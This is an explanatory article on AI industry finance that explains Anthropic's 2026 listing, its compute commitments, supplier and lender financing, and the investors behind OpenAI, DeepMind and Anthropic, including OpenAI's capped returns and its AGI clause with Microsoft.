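### What Anthropic received from its listing

News reports put the size of Anthropic's listing at $79 billion, $81 billion, $107 billion or nearly $120 billion. All four figures are correct, but they cover different sets of shares. The $79 billion figure covers only the 956.35 million new shares in the original offering, at $83 each. Adding the 23.65 million shares that existing shareholders sold for about $2 billion gives the $81 billion total in Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026).

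Two further sales account for the larger totals. The banks that handled the offering, known as underwriters, had an option to buy 147 million additional new shares at the offer price, before their fee, and they used it in full. Seven companies also bought non-voting shares directly from Anthropic: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. They paid the same $83 as the public. The share counts in this table are from the closing announcement by Anthropic (2026):

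| Anthropic's November 2026 share sales | Million shares | $ billion at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| New shares in the original offering | 956.4 | 79.4 |
| New shares under the banks' option | 147.0 | 12.2 |
| New shares sold privately to seven companies | 313.3 | 26.0 |
| **Paid to Anthropic, before fees** | **1,416.6** | **117.6** |
| Shares sold by existing shareholders | 23.6 | 2.0 |
| **All sales** | **1,440.3** | **119.5** |

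The $107 billion total combines the $81 billion offering and the private sale but leaves out the banks' option. The nearly $120 billion total includes all three. The most useful figure for understanding who funds AI companies is the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep after fees and expenses. The previous owners gave up about 8% of the company in exchange.

Google and AMD had already conditionally promised about $12.5 billion of that money. As Zinner points out, Google paid about $10 billion for its new shares, but Anthropic can now ask Google for $10 billion less in future financing. AMD's $2.5 billion counts towards an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic puts AMD's chips to use. The listing therefore added about $105 billion to the money Anthropic could already hope to receive.

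Even on the narrowest count, the offering broke the record set by SpaceX's listing in June. That listing was worth $75 billion, or $86.25 billion with the banks' option, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Within six months, share buyers had provided well over $150 billion to two companies that develop frontier models, although SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to pay for.

### How little of its investors' money Anthropic had used

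By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion, or 7%, of the $141 billion it had raised from investors before the listing. OpenAI expects to burn about $45 billion in 2026 alone.

The $10 billion is roughly what Anthropic has needed from investors over its whole history, on top of the cash from its business. It isn't the full cost of building its models. The company spent $17.5 billion on operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, and customers paid for almost all of that. Paying staff partly in shares has also reduced the cash it needed from investors.

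At the end of June, only Google and the investment group Berkshire Hathaway held more cash than Anthropic among companies other than banks, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Anthropic had so much unspent money partly because the May round supplied 46% of all the money it had raised, and by October it had had only five months to spend it. Its revenue was also growing so fast that it needed less of the money than it might have expected.

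However, Anthropic has promised to spend much more than it holds. Rijo reports that the amended prospectus listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is more than Mowshowitz's earlier estimate, and the payments stretch over about two decades. If nothing else had changed since October, the listing would have raised Anthropic's cash to about $248 billion, or 28% of these commitments. The other $650 billion or so would have to come from customers, lenders or future investors.

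About $70.7 billion of the commitments is due in the twelve months after September 2026. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because companies often pay for things before or after they record the cost, but spending will probably rise steeply. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level and these costs rose to $70.7 billion, Anthropic would have a shortfall of roughly $30 billion a year. Its cash would cover that for several years, or much less time if later payments are larger.

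Williams thinks annual revenue needs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the commitments to pay off, and at the third-quarter pace it is about $68 billion. Anthropic's investors therefore pay for very little of what it does today, but they carry much of the risk that customers won't want all the computing capacity it has ordered. Having this much cash probably also makes suppliers more willing to accept such large orders.

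OpenAI has taken a similar risk from a weaker financial position. In July, The Information put its commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion, as Deutscher notes. That is about three-quarters of Anthropic's total, but OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was more than 20 times Anthropic's. OpenAI's investors therefore have to fund its current losses as well as back its future orders.

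### Parent companies

An AI laboratory owned by a profitable company doesn't have to hold a funding round. DeepMind, for example, needs a budget from Alphabet, but no investor has to agree on what DeepMind is worth. The money still comes from owners, because Alphabet could otherwise pay its profits to shareholders or invest them elsewhere. OpenAI took about three months to raise $11 billion in the autumn, while Alphabet spent more than four times that amount on capital goods in a single quarter.

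Alphabet and Meta both now spend more on capital goods than their operations bring in. This table uses the third-quarter results that Rijo and Gerut reported, and works out cash from operations by adding capital spending back to free cash flow:

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 127.6 | 64.6 |
| Cash from operations | 42.3 | 32.8 |
| Capital spending | 51.4 | 34.9 |
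| **Free cash flow** | **−9.1** | **−2.1** |
| Capital spending per dollar of revenue | 40 cents | 54 cents |

Capital spending is only a rough guide to what the two companies spend on frontier AI, because it includes equipment for other products and leaves out researchers' pay. Neither company publishes full accounts for its AI laboratory. But the table shows that profits alone no longer cover the expansion, even at two of the world's most profitable companies.

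Alphabet has raised money from outside investors to cover its cash shortfall. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $41.1 billion of stock and notes, four and a half times that quarter's shortfall, so it was also raising money for later spending or other purposes. Meta's shortfall was small enough to cover from savings.

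Outside shareholders have limited power over this spending too. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes. Other investors who think the companies are spending too much on AI can sell their shares, which lowers the share price but takes no cash from the company. A lower price would affect Alphabet more than Meta, because Alphabet has been selling new stock.

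xAI has used both kinds of funding. It raised $20 billion from outside investors in January 2026, and SpaceX bought it a month later. SpaceX then raised at least $75 billion in its June listing, at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. People who bought those shares for the rockets or the satellite internet service also became investors in Grok.

SpaceX's AI business needs the money. In the third quarter, its capital spending exceeded its revenue by $8.9 billion, before counting wages, electricity and other running costs. At that pace, the gap would use up $75 billion in about two years. Profits from the rest of SpaceX may cover part of the gap, and rent from competitors covers some of it too. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, although either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It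 Up*. A full quarter's rent would be $3.75 billion, about half of the AI business's third-quarter revenue.

### Funding AI without using a chatbot

Suppose a hotel pays Google $3 when someone clicks on its search advertisement. On Alphabet's third-quarter averages, about $2 goes on running the business and taxes, leaving $1 as cash from operations. But Alphabet spends $1.21 on data centres and other capital goods for every $3 it takes in. The $1 covers most of that, and the other 21 cents comes from savings or outside investors.

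The person who searched has paid Google nothing and may never have opened Gemini. The hotel paid for the advertisement to get that person's attention, and it probably recovers the cost through its room prices.

About 3.5 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps each day. In the third quarter, Meta's revenue was about $18 per daily user and its capital spending was about $10. Advertising in ChatGPT brings in about $2.20 a year for each free user. A person who uses Instagram every day and avoids chatbots may well bring in more money for a frontier developer's parent company than a free ChatGPT user brings in for OpenAI.

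Some of this money also reaches developers outside the group. Google bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares with money from the same pool as its other spending, so people who use Google Search help to fund Claude as well as Gemini. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its customers help to fund both. Someone who cancels ChatGPT but still shops at Amazon adds a little to the money Amazon uses to pay OpenAI.

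These amounts are averages that show where the money comes from. If one person stopped searching, Alphabet would hardly change its data centre plans, since it would lose only a few clicks and can borrow on good terms.

### Chinese developers

China's main developers rely on the same kinds of owners, but the publicly known sums are much smaller. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent pay for their models largely from existing businesses such as online shopping, advertising and games. In February 2025, Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Alphabet spent nearly that much on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026.

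The hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its early models with trading profits, so DeepSeek could publish them without first raising money from venture investors or building a large business. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, raised money in the more common way, by selling shares to venture funds and larger technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent.

Two smaller developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised roughly $600 million each. Anthropic's listing raised nearly 200 times as much as either. Zhipu had earlier received money from investment funds of several Chinese local governments, which often back companies they hope will bring jobs and technology to their area. More money would help Zhipu and MiniMax only up to a point, because US export controls restrict which advanced chips they can buy.

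## Chip makers, cloud companies and lenders as sources of money

Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, or $1.32 for every dollar of OpenAI's revenue. Few suppliers would let a customer's bills exceed its revenue, but Microsoft owned a large part of OpenAI and could expect other investors to keep funding it. Most of the big companies that now sell computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic also own shares in them or have promised them credit. Through this supplier financing, they may be partly paying for their own sales. Lenders in turn fund the suppliers' chips and data centres because a developer has promised to rent them for years.

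### A round trip between Amazon and OpenAI

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI shares on 31 March, according to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). OpenAI became a bigger customer of Amazon at the same time. It already had a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon announced that the two companies would expand it by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI will use about two gigawatts of Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs itself. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces.)

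Amazon records revenue when it delivers the computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, or about 39 cents per dollar of sales, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). If OpenAI's contract is equally profitable, Amazon will spend about $9 billion on chips, electricity and labour to provide $15 billion of service. Once OpenAI has paid for that service, Amazon will have its money back and still own the shares, so it will in effect have bought $15 billion of OpenAI for about $9 billion. The real discount is probably smaller, because very large customers negotiate lower prices.

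Amazon can also record a gain on its OpenAI shares if later investors pay more for theirs. It did this with Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, raising the value of its preferred stock by $12.3 billion, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). OpenAI's valuation was more than 40% higher in its autumn round than in its March round, and raising the value of Amazon's $15 billion stake by 40% would add about $6 billion to Amazon's profit. Amazon would get no cash from that gain unless it sold the shares.

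OpenAI won't necessarily pay Amazon with the same dollars Amazon invested, though. Amazon says OpenAI's use of Trainium under the new commitment only starts to grow in 2027, and at OpenAI's current rate of cash burn, Amazon's $15 billion lasts about four months. By the time most of the new bills arrive, OpenAI will have spent that money on other things, including Microsoft's bills, and will have to pay Amazon with money from customers or other investors. The $15 billion is also only 11% of the $138 billion in the two AWS agreements.

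The money Nvidia invests usually returns to it through another company. Nvidia committed $30 billion in the same funding round, and OpenAI announced that it would use three gigawatts of Nvidia-based capacity to run models and two gigawatts to train them. Many of the Nvidia chips that OpenAI already uses belong to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI. Nvidia can therefore be paid years before OpenAI has paid the rent, and the cloud company carries the risk in the meantime.

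### Cash, credits and conditional instalments

OpenAI could spend Amazon's $15 billion on anything, including salaries. Cloud credits are less flexible because they can only buy the supplier's own services. A $10 billion credit also costs the supplier less than $10 billion to honour. Microsoft reportedly provided much of its $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 as computing power, so that figure overstated both what Microsoft gave up and what OpenAI could freely spend.

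Amazon must invest its other $35 billion only if OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, though it can choose to invest sooner. The agreement lapses if Amazon hasn't invested the money by the end of 2028. OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 would trigger the payment, subject to some further conditions. OpenAI would then receive the money when it could also raise money from the public, and might never receive it if it were too weak to list.

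Nvidia at first planned a similar but larger investment. In 2025 it said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI put Nvidia's systems to use. O'Brien reported in *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion Investment from Amazon, Nvidia, and SoftBank* that the plan was "on ice" by February 2026. At least $70 billion of the announced amount had not reached OpenAI.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft at Anthropic

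Anthropic depends on three cloud companies that are its investors, suppliers, resellers and competitors. The table shows the minimum it must spend with each, according to its amended prospectus as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum, $ billion | Contract ends | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | July 2033 | 16.5 |
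| Amazon | 110.0 | April 2036 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | June 2033 | 6.7 |
| **Total** | **276.2** | | **about 34** |

By the end of June, Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). It has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. This additional investment is close to a pure round trip, since Amazon releases the money as its business with Anthropic grows. Google's remaining promise depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, so it also requires Anthropic to keep selling to other customers. Even if Amazon invested the full $33 billion and Anthropic spent all of it at AWS, it would cover only 30% of the $110 billion minimum.

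Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to keep money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements instead of taking repayment in cash, which ties the two companies together even more closely.

The three companies also sell Claude to their own customers through online marketplaces. A bank that already rents computers from AWS can add Claude to its account and pay for it on the same bill. Amazon collects the money, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. This lets Anthropic reach thousands of companies without negotiating a contract with each one.

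Sales through cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's and Google's made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting, puts the fees Anthropic paid in 2025 at $351 million, about 16 cents per dollar of sales through Amazon and Google. At that rate, deducting the fees would lower Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 by about 8%.

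The bank's payment passes through Amazon, but it is a real sale to an outside customer, so marketplace revenue is very different from what Amazon pays for its own use of Claude. Selling through marketplaces still gives Amazon and Google a lot of influence. They can see Anthropic's prices, and they decide how hard to promote Claude alongside their own models. At the end of 2025, they were also collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

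### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Several very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments appeared in 2026:

| Date of the count | $ billion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 54.6 | Hosting and compute that Anthropic can't cancel |
| September 2026 | 518 | Leaked draft: at least a decade's spending with six partners |
| October 2026 | about 800 | Mowshowitz's count from the public prospectus |
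| 10 November 2026 | 900.9 | All purchase and lease obligations in the last count |

The totals grew partly because Anthropic signed new contracts during the year and partly because the later counts include more kinds of obligation. None of these totals is simply a debt. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that about 80% of the $518 billion was for commitments that Anthropic either couldn't cancel or had to pay regardless of how much it used.

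The words in Dina's title come from the draft prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." If Anthropic's business shrank and it needed only $100 billion of Google's computing power by July 2033, it would still owe Google the other $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Amazon's contract works the same way. Anthropic can leave either contract early only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. With Microsoft, it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

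Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is much easier to leave. The deal has grown since SpaceX disclosed payments of $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic will now pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which it expects in December 2026. It could pay up to $120.5 billion over the full term, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only several months of rent. Anthropic's table of commitments, by contrast, understates its planned spending. It leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips because the amount depends on how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic uses it.

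Anthropic's bills also grow over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of the total is due before the end of 2030. After the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months, the bills average about $117 billion a year through 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, bills of $117 billion a year would require about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its third-quarter pace.

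Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it, and many of them can cut back at short notice. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That is 15% of the bills due in the year after September. Anthropic has begun to offer lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum for several years.

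Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. The company loses customers to competitors if it buys too little, and may be unable to pay if it buys too much. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are well calibrated, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that revenue will fall short of the plan.

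### Borrowing against a developer's promise

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies have to build or buy what Anthropic will rent, and Anthropic's leases help them borrow the money to do so.

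Suppose a builder needs $10 billion for a data centre. Lenders won't provide most of that for a building with no tenant, so the builder first gets an AI developer to sign a 20-year lease at $1.2 billion a year. The builder then borrows $8 billion at 7% interest. The rent covers the first year's interest of $560 million and leaves enough to pay off the loan gradually. If the AI developer stops paying, the builder has to find another tenant, perhaps at a lower rent. If it can't, the lenders may lose part of their money. TeraWulf, a data centre company, has signed a 20-year lease with Anthropic for a campus in Kentucky that will draw about 401 megawatts.

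Chips are harder to borrow against than buildings because they lose value much faster. Cape Fear Advisors used several companies' filings to trace a financing for Anthropic that deals with this problem by adding a guarantor. A separate company, which has about $35 billion of debt, bought Google-designed AI chips and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips and supplies them, guarantees $29 billion of that debt.

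As long as Anthropic pays its rent, the leasing company can pay its lenders. If Anthropic can't pay, Broadcom has to cover the debt it guaranteed, while the lenders behind the other $6 billion or so depend on the chips and any rent the chips can still earn. Broadcom carries most of the risk that Anthropic fails, though it appears in the deal mainly as a supplier.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for rent on chips under a separate lease. Instead of paying a quarterly bill in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, a written promise to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion if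 Anthropic left it unpaid for five years.

That is expensive credit, given that the US government was paying about 5% on ten-year bonds in late October. Anthropic has so much cash after its listing that it may never need to use the notes, but they would help it through a bad year. Dina reports that Broadcom itself has sought $60 billion of debt to fund its chips, so Broadcom's lenders may be relying on Anthropic without having lent to it.

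### Why loans are expensive for OpenAI

A lender to OpenAI can get back at most the loan plus interest, so it has to care much more than a shareholder about the chance that the company fails.

OpenAI's accounts would worry most lenders. Because it runs at a large loss, it would have to pay interest with money from its next investors. It also has few assets for lenders to claim. At the end of 2025 it had just over $50 billion of assets, according to Zitron, and almost half of that was cash, which it is quickly using up.

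If lenders thought OpenAI had a 10% chance of failing each year, and expected to recover half of what they were owed if it did, they would expect to lose about 5% a year. They would have to charge roughly 10.5% to expect the same return as on government bonds paying 5%. On $50 billion of loans, the interest would be more than $5 billion a year, about 15% of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. The 10% failure rate is only an assumption, but the example shows how much doubts about a borrower can raise the interest rate it pays.

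OpenAI may therefore do better by renting from a cloud company that has steady profits and can borrow more cheaply. The rent includes the cloud company's interest costs, its profit, and a charge for the risk that OpenAI can't pay.

### Do these deals inflate demand?

The main criticism of supplier financing is that it lets suppliers fund their own sales. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends all of it on the company's services, the cloud company's sales rise by $10 billion although no outside customer has paid anything. Shareholders may take the growth as a sign of strong demand and push up the supplier's share price, which makes it easier to fund the next deal. Around 2000, the telephone equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to young telecom companies that bought their equipment. Many of those customers failed, and the equipment makers lost both the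 loans and future sales.

Amazon's accounts show why shareholders might worry. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of the $578 billion of future sales that AWS had under contract at the end of September. If OpenAI still has to spend most of its $138 billion, the two developers account for around 40% of that total. Gains on Amazon's stake in Anthropic have also greatly affected Amazon's profits. In one quarter of 2026, these gains exceeded the income from its advertising business (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

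The usual reply is that suppliers in many industries help customers pay. Car makers lend to their buyers, for example, and the demand for cars is still real because buyers drive them and repay the loans from their wages. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that customers were "gobbling" up new AI capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it. Those customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, so his remark doesn't settle whether the demand is real. Amazon's shares fell 7% that evening, partly because investors were worried about how much cash it was using.

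A better test is whether the developer's own customers pay enough to cover its computing bill:

| $ billion | Revenue | Computing bill | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (Microsoft's charges only) | 13.1 | 17.2 | $0.76 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1.2 | about 2.3 | about $0.50 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

By this test, Anthropic no longer needs its suppliers' investments to pay for the computing power it uses. OpenAI did need outside money in 2025, though not necessarily from its suppliers. A low ratio doesn't prove that demand is fake. Anthropic's ratio was even lower than OpenAI's in early 2025, and its customers' spending then grew far faster than its bills.

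SoftBank and Microsoft together supplied only about 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft paid OpenAI about $1 for every $57 it charged OpenAI. Circular payments therefore made up very little of OpenAI's revenue, although investors' money funded a good deal of its spending. Circular payments are harder to measure at Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all buy its models for their own use or products and the available figures don't show how much they pay. Some outside customers of both developers are start-ups that pay with their own investors' money, so these sales may also depend on enthusiasm for AI.

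Use of the capacity is harder to fake. A developer that had signed contracts only to please its investors would probably have idle chips and be paying Google the difference. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which is strong evidence that it had too little capacity for its plans, although some of that compute may have gone to research instead of paying customers.

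This evidence is about present demand, but most of the commitments are for the years after 2027. Even if Anthropic's customers are real, they could use much less computing capacity than it has promised to pay for. In that case, cloud companies with minimum contracts could demand payment for unused capacity, Broadcom might have to honour its guarantee, and some builders would have to look for new tenants.

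## Investors who expect superintelligence, and the terms they accepted

Amazon can profit from OpenAI even if AI never gets much better, because OpenAI rents Amazon's computers. Other investors have no such business, and some of them openly expect superintelligence. People who took that prospect seriously, whether with hope or fear, supplied much of the first money for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, when none of the three had anything to sell. They seem to supply a much smaller part of the money today. Investors committed about $305 billion in the three largest share sales by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, including $30 billion from SoftBank, the large buyer that most clearly expects superintelligence.

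### What investors want

Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, expects superintelligence to transform nearly every industry. He hopes to profit by having SoftBank own a large part of the company that builds it.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has bought shares in AI developers largely to influence how safely they build their systems. He fears that superintelligence could kill everyone, and he has argued that his money can replace money from investors who care less about the danger.

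An investor doesn't need a view about superintelligence to put money into an AI company. Amazon wants customers for its chips and data centres, and a pension fund might buy Anthropic shares because revenue has grown quickly.

These motives can overlap. Tallinn gets richer if Anthropic succeeds, and someone at Amazon may well expect superintelligence. Outsiders have to judge investors' motives by what they say and do, and some of that evidence is much better than the rest.

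Public statements are the weakest evidence that an investor expects superintelligence, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and can benefit. Son's OpenAI shares, for example, become more valuable if other people come to share his expectations. The terms that investors accept are better evidence, since they can involve giving up votes or part of the profits. The best evidence is usually investment in a laboratory with no product, because the investors can't be relying on present sales. Even they may be betting on something else, such as a larger company paying well for the laboratory's staff.

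### DeepMind's first backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. They had no product and no firm plan for one, so most venture funds had little reason to meet them. Hassabis and Legg instead went to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference about superintelligence that PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel helped fund. They met Thiel on that trip, and he became DeepMind's first big backer. The journalist Cade Metz reports that Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the first £2 million.

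Tallinn and Elon Musk also invested early in DeepMind. Musk has said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology, not to earn a return. When Google offered to buy the company, he tried to put together a competing bid, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson. The attempted bid is better evidence of his motives than the remark, since someone who wanted only a return would have been happy to sell to Google.

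Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. The founders got Google to agree to an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The early investors made a large profit but lost whatever influence their shares had given them, only a few years after buying in. Anyone who invests in a start-up to make it safer has this problem, because a successful start-up often ends up with a new owner.

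### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. The funders included Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services.

OpenAI's non-profit received about $130.5 million in donations, or 13% of the $1 billion it had announced. In 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI stated that less than $45 million had come from him and more than $90 million from other donors. It also published a November 2015 email in which Musk urged the founders to announce $1 billion instead of $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless". He offered to cover whatever the others didn't provide, but he left the board in 2018 after a disagreement about who should control OpenAI.

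Announced commitments are weak evidence. OpenAI's billion-dollar figure, for example, helped it look like a serious competitor to Google when it was hiring researchers, and the donors could change their minds later.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, one of OpenAI's largest donors, granted it $30 million over three years. The foundation mainly gives away the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation wrote at the time that it expected more benefit from its partnership with OpenAI, including a say in how OpenAI handled safety, than from the money itself. A donor gets no share of the profits, so the grant is much clearer evidence of a wish for influence than buying shares would be.

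### Returns capped at 100 times

By 2019, OpenAI, a non-profit, needed far more money than donors were giving. It set up a company under the non-profit's control that could take money from investors and pay them a limited return. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures put in $50 million, so at a cap of 100 times it could receive up to $5 billion.

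OpenAI warned investors that they might lose their whole investment. It advised them to view the money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. At a public event in May 2019, Altman said OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue. He said it had informally promised investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return, and he admitted that this sounded like a joke from a television comedy.

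The warning makes the first investors sound like firm believers in AGI, but the cap suggests something more complicated. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million. The investor thinks OpenAI has a 10% chance of ordinary success, which would return 20 times the money, and a 1% chance of building superintelligence, which would return 10,000 times:

| Expected payment on $10 million | Without a cap | With a cap of 100 times |
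|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success (10% chance) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Superintelligence (1% chance) | $1,000 million | $10 million |
| **Total** | **$1,020 million** | **$30 million** |

The cap costs this investor nothing if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but it cuts the payout from superintelligence by 99%. The investment still looks good because it returns three times the money on average, but someone who cared only about the payout from superintelligence would have had a strong reason to object. The investors who accepted the cap probably either didn't count on returns above 100 times their money or were content for the non-profit to receive the excess.

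Later investors wanted the caps gone. In October 2024, investors who put in $6.6 billion got the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years. A $40 billion round that SoftBank led in 2025 would have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't finished the change by the end of the year.

OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation can also get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Altman had argued in May 2025 that capping investors' returns made sense when one developer might dominate AGI, but not when many strong companies were working on it.

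This change matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable. Under the old caps, nearly all further profits would eventually have gone to the non-profit, whereas with ordinary shares most of them go to investors and employees. Investors who demanded the change therefore stand to gain a great deal from superintelligence. Even without superintelligence, they had reason to want ordinary shares, which are much easier to value and to sell on a stock market.

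### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and raised its total to about $13 billion over the following years. In return, it got a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products. The licence didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. Under the original terms, according to AI Productivity, Microsoft's commercial licence would then become void and OpenAI would no longer have to share that technology.

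The clause was meant to keep AGI under the non-profit's control. It also meant that if OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft could lose the partnership just as it became most valuable. This gave OpenAI bargaining power, because there is no agreed test for AGI and OpenAI's own board would decide whether the company had built it.

A later agreement narrowed that freedom. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This makes sense as a contract term because Microsoft would keep its access at least until OpenAI's technology was capable of paying those investors in full. On OpenAI's own projections, which show it using up cash through 2030, it wouldn't actually earn such profits for many years.

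OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again in October 2025, when OpenAI adopted ordinary shares. If OpenAI claimed to have reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to confirm it. If the panel did, OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, but Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

In February 2026, Amazon's deal with OpenAI further strained OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Willison (2026) quotes a joint statement from the same month in which OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, had not changed. The two companies dropped the arrangement two months later.

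OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* sets out the terms that have applied since 27 April 2026. Microsoft has a licence through 2032, but OpenAI can now offer the same technology to others. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and iClarified (2026) both read those words as the end of the AGI clause.

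| Terms from | Who decides whether OpenAI has AGI | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Its licence to the new technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, using a test of about $100 billion in profits | Its licence to the new technology |
| October 2025 | A panel of experts, if OpenAI claims to have it | Its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

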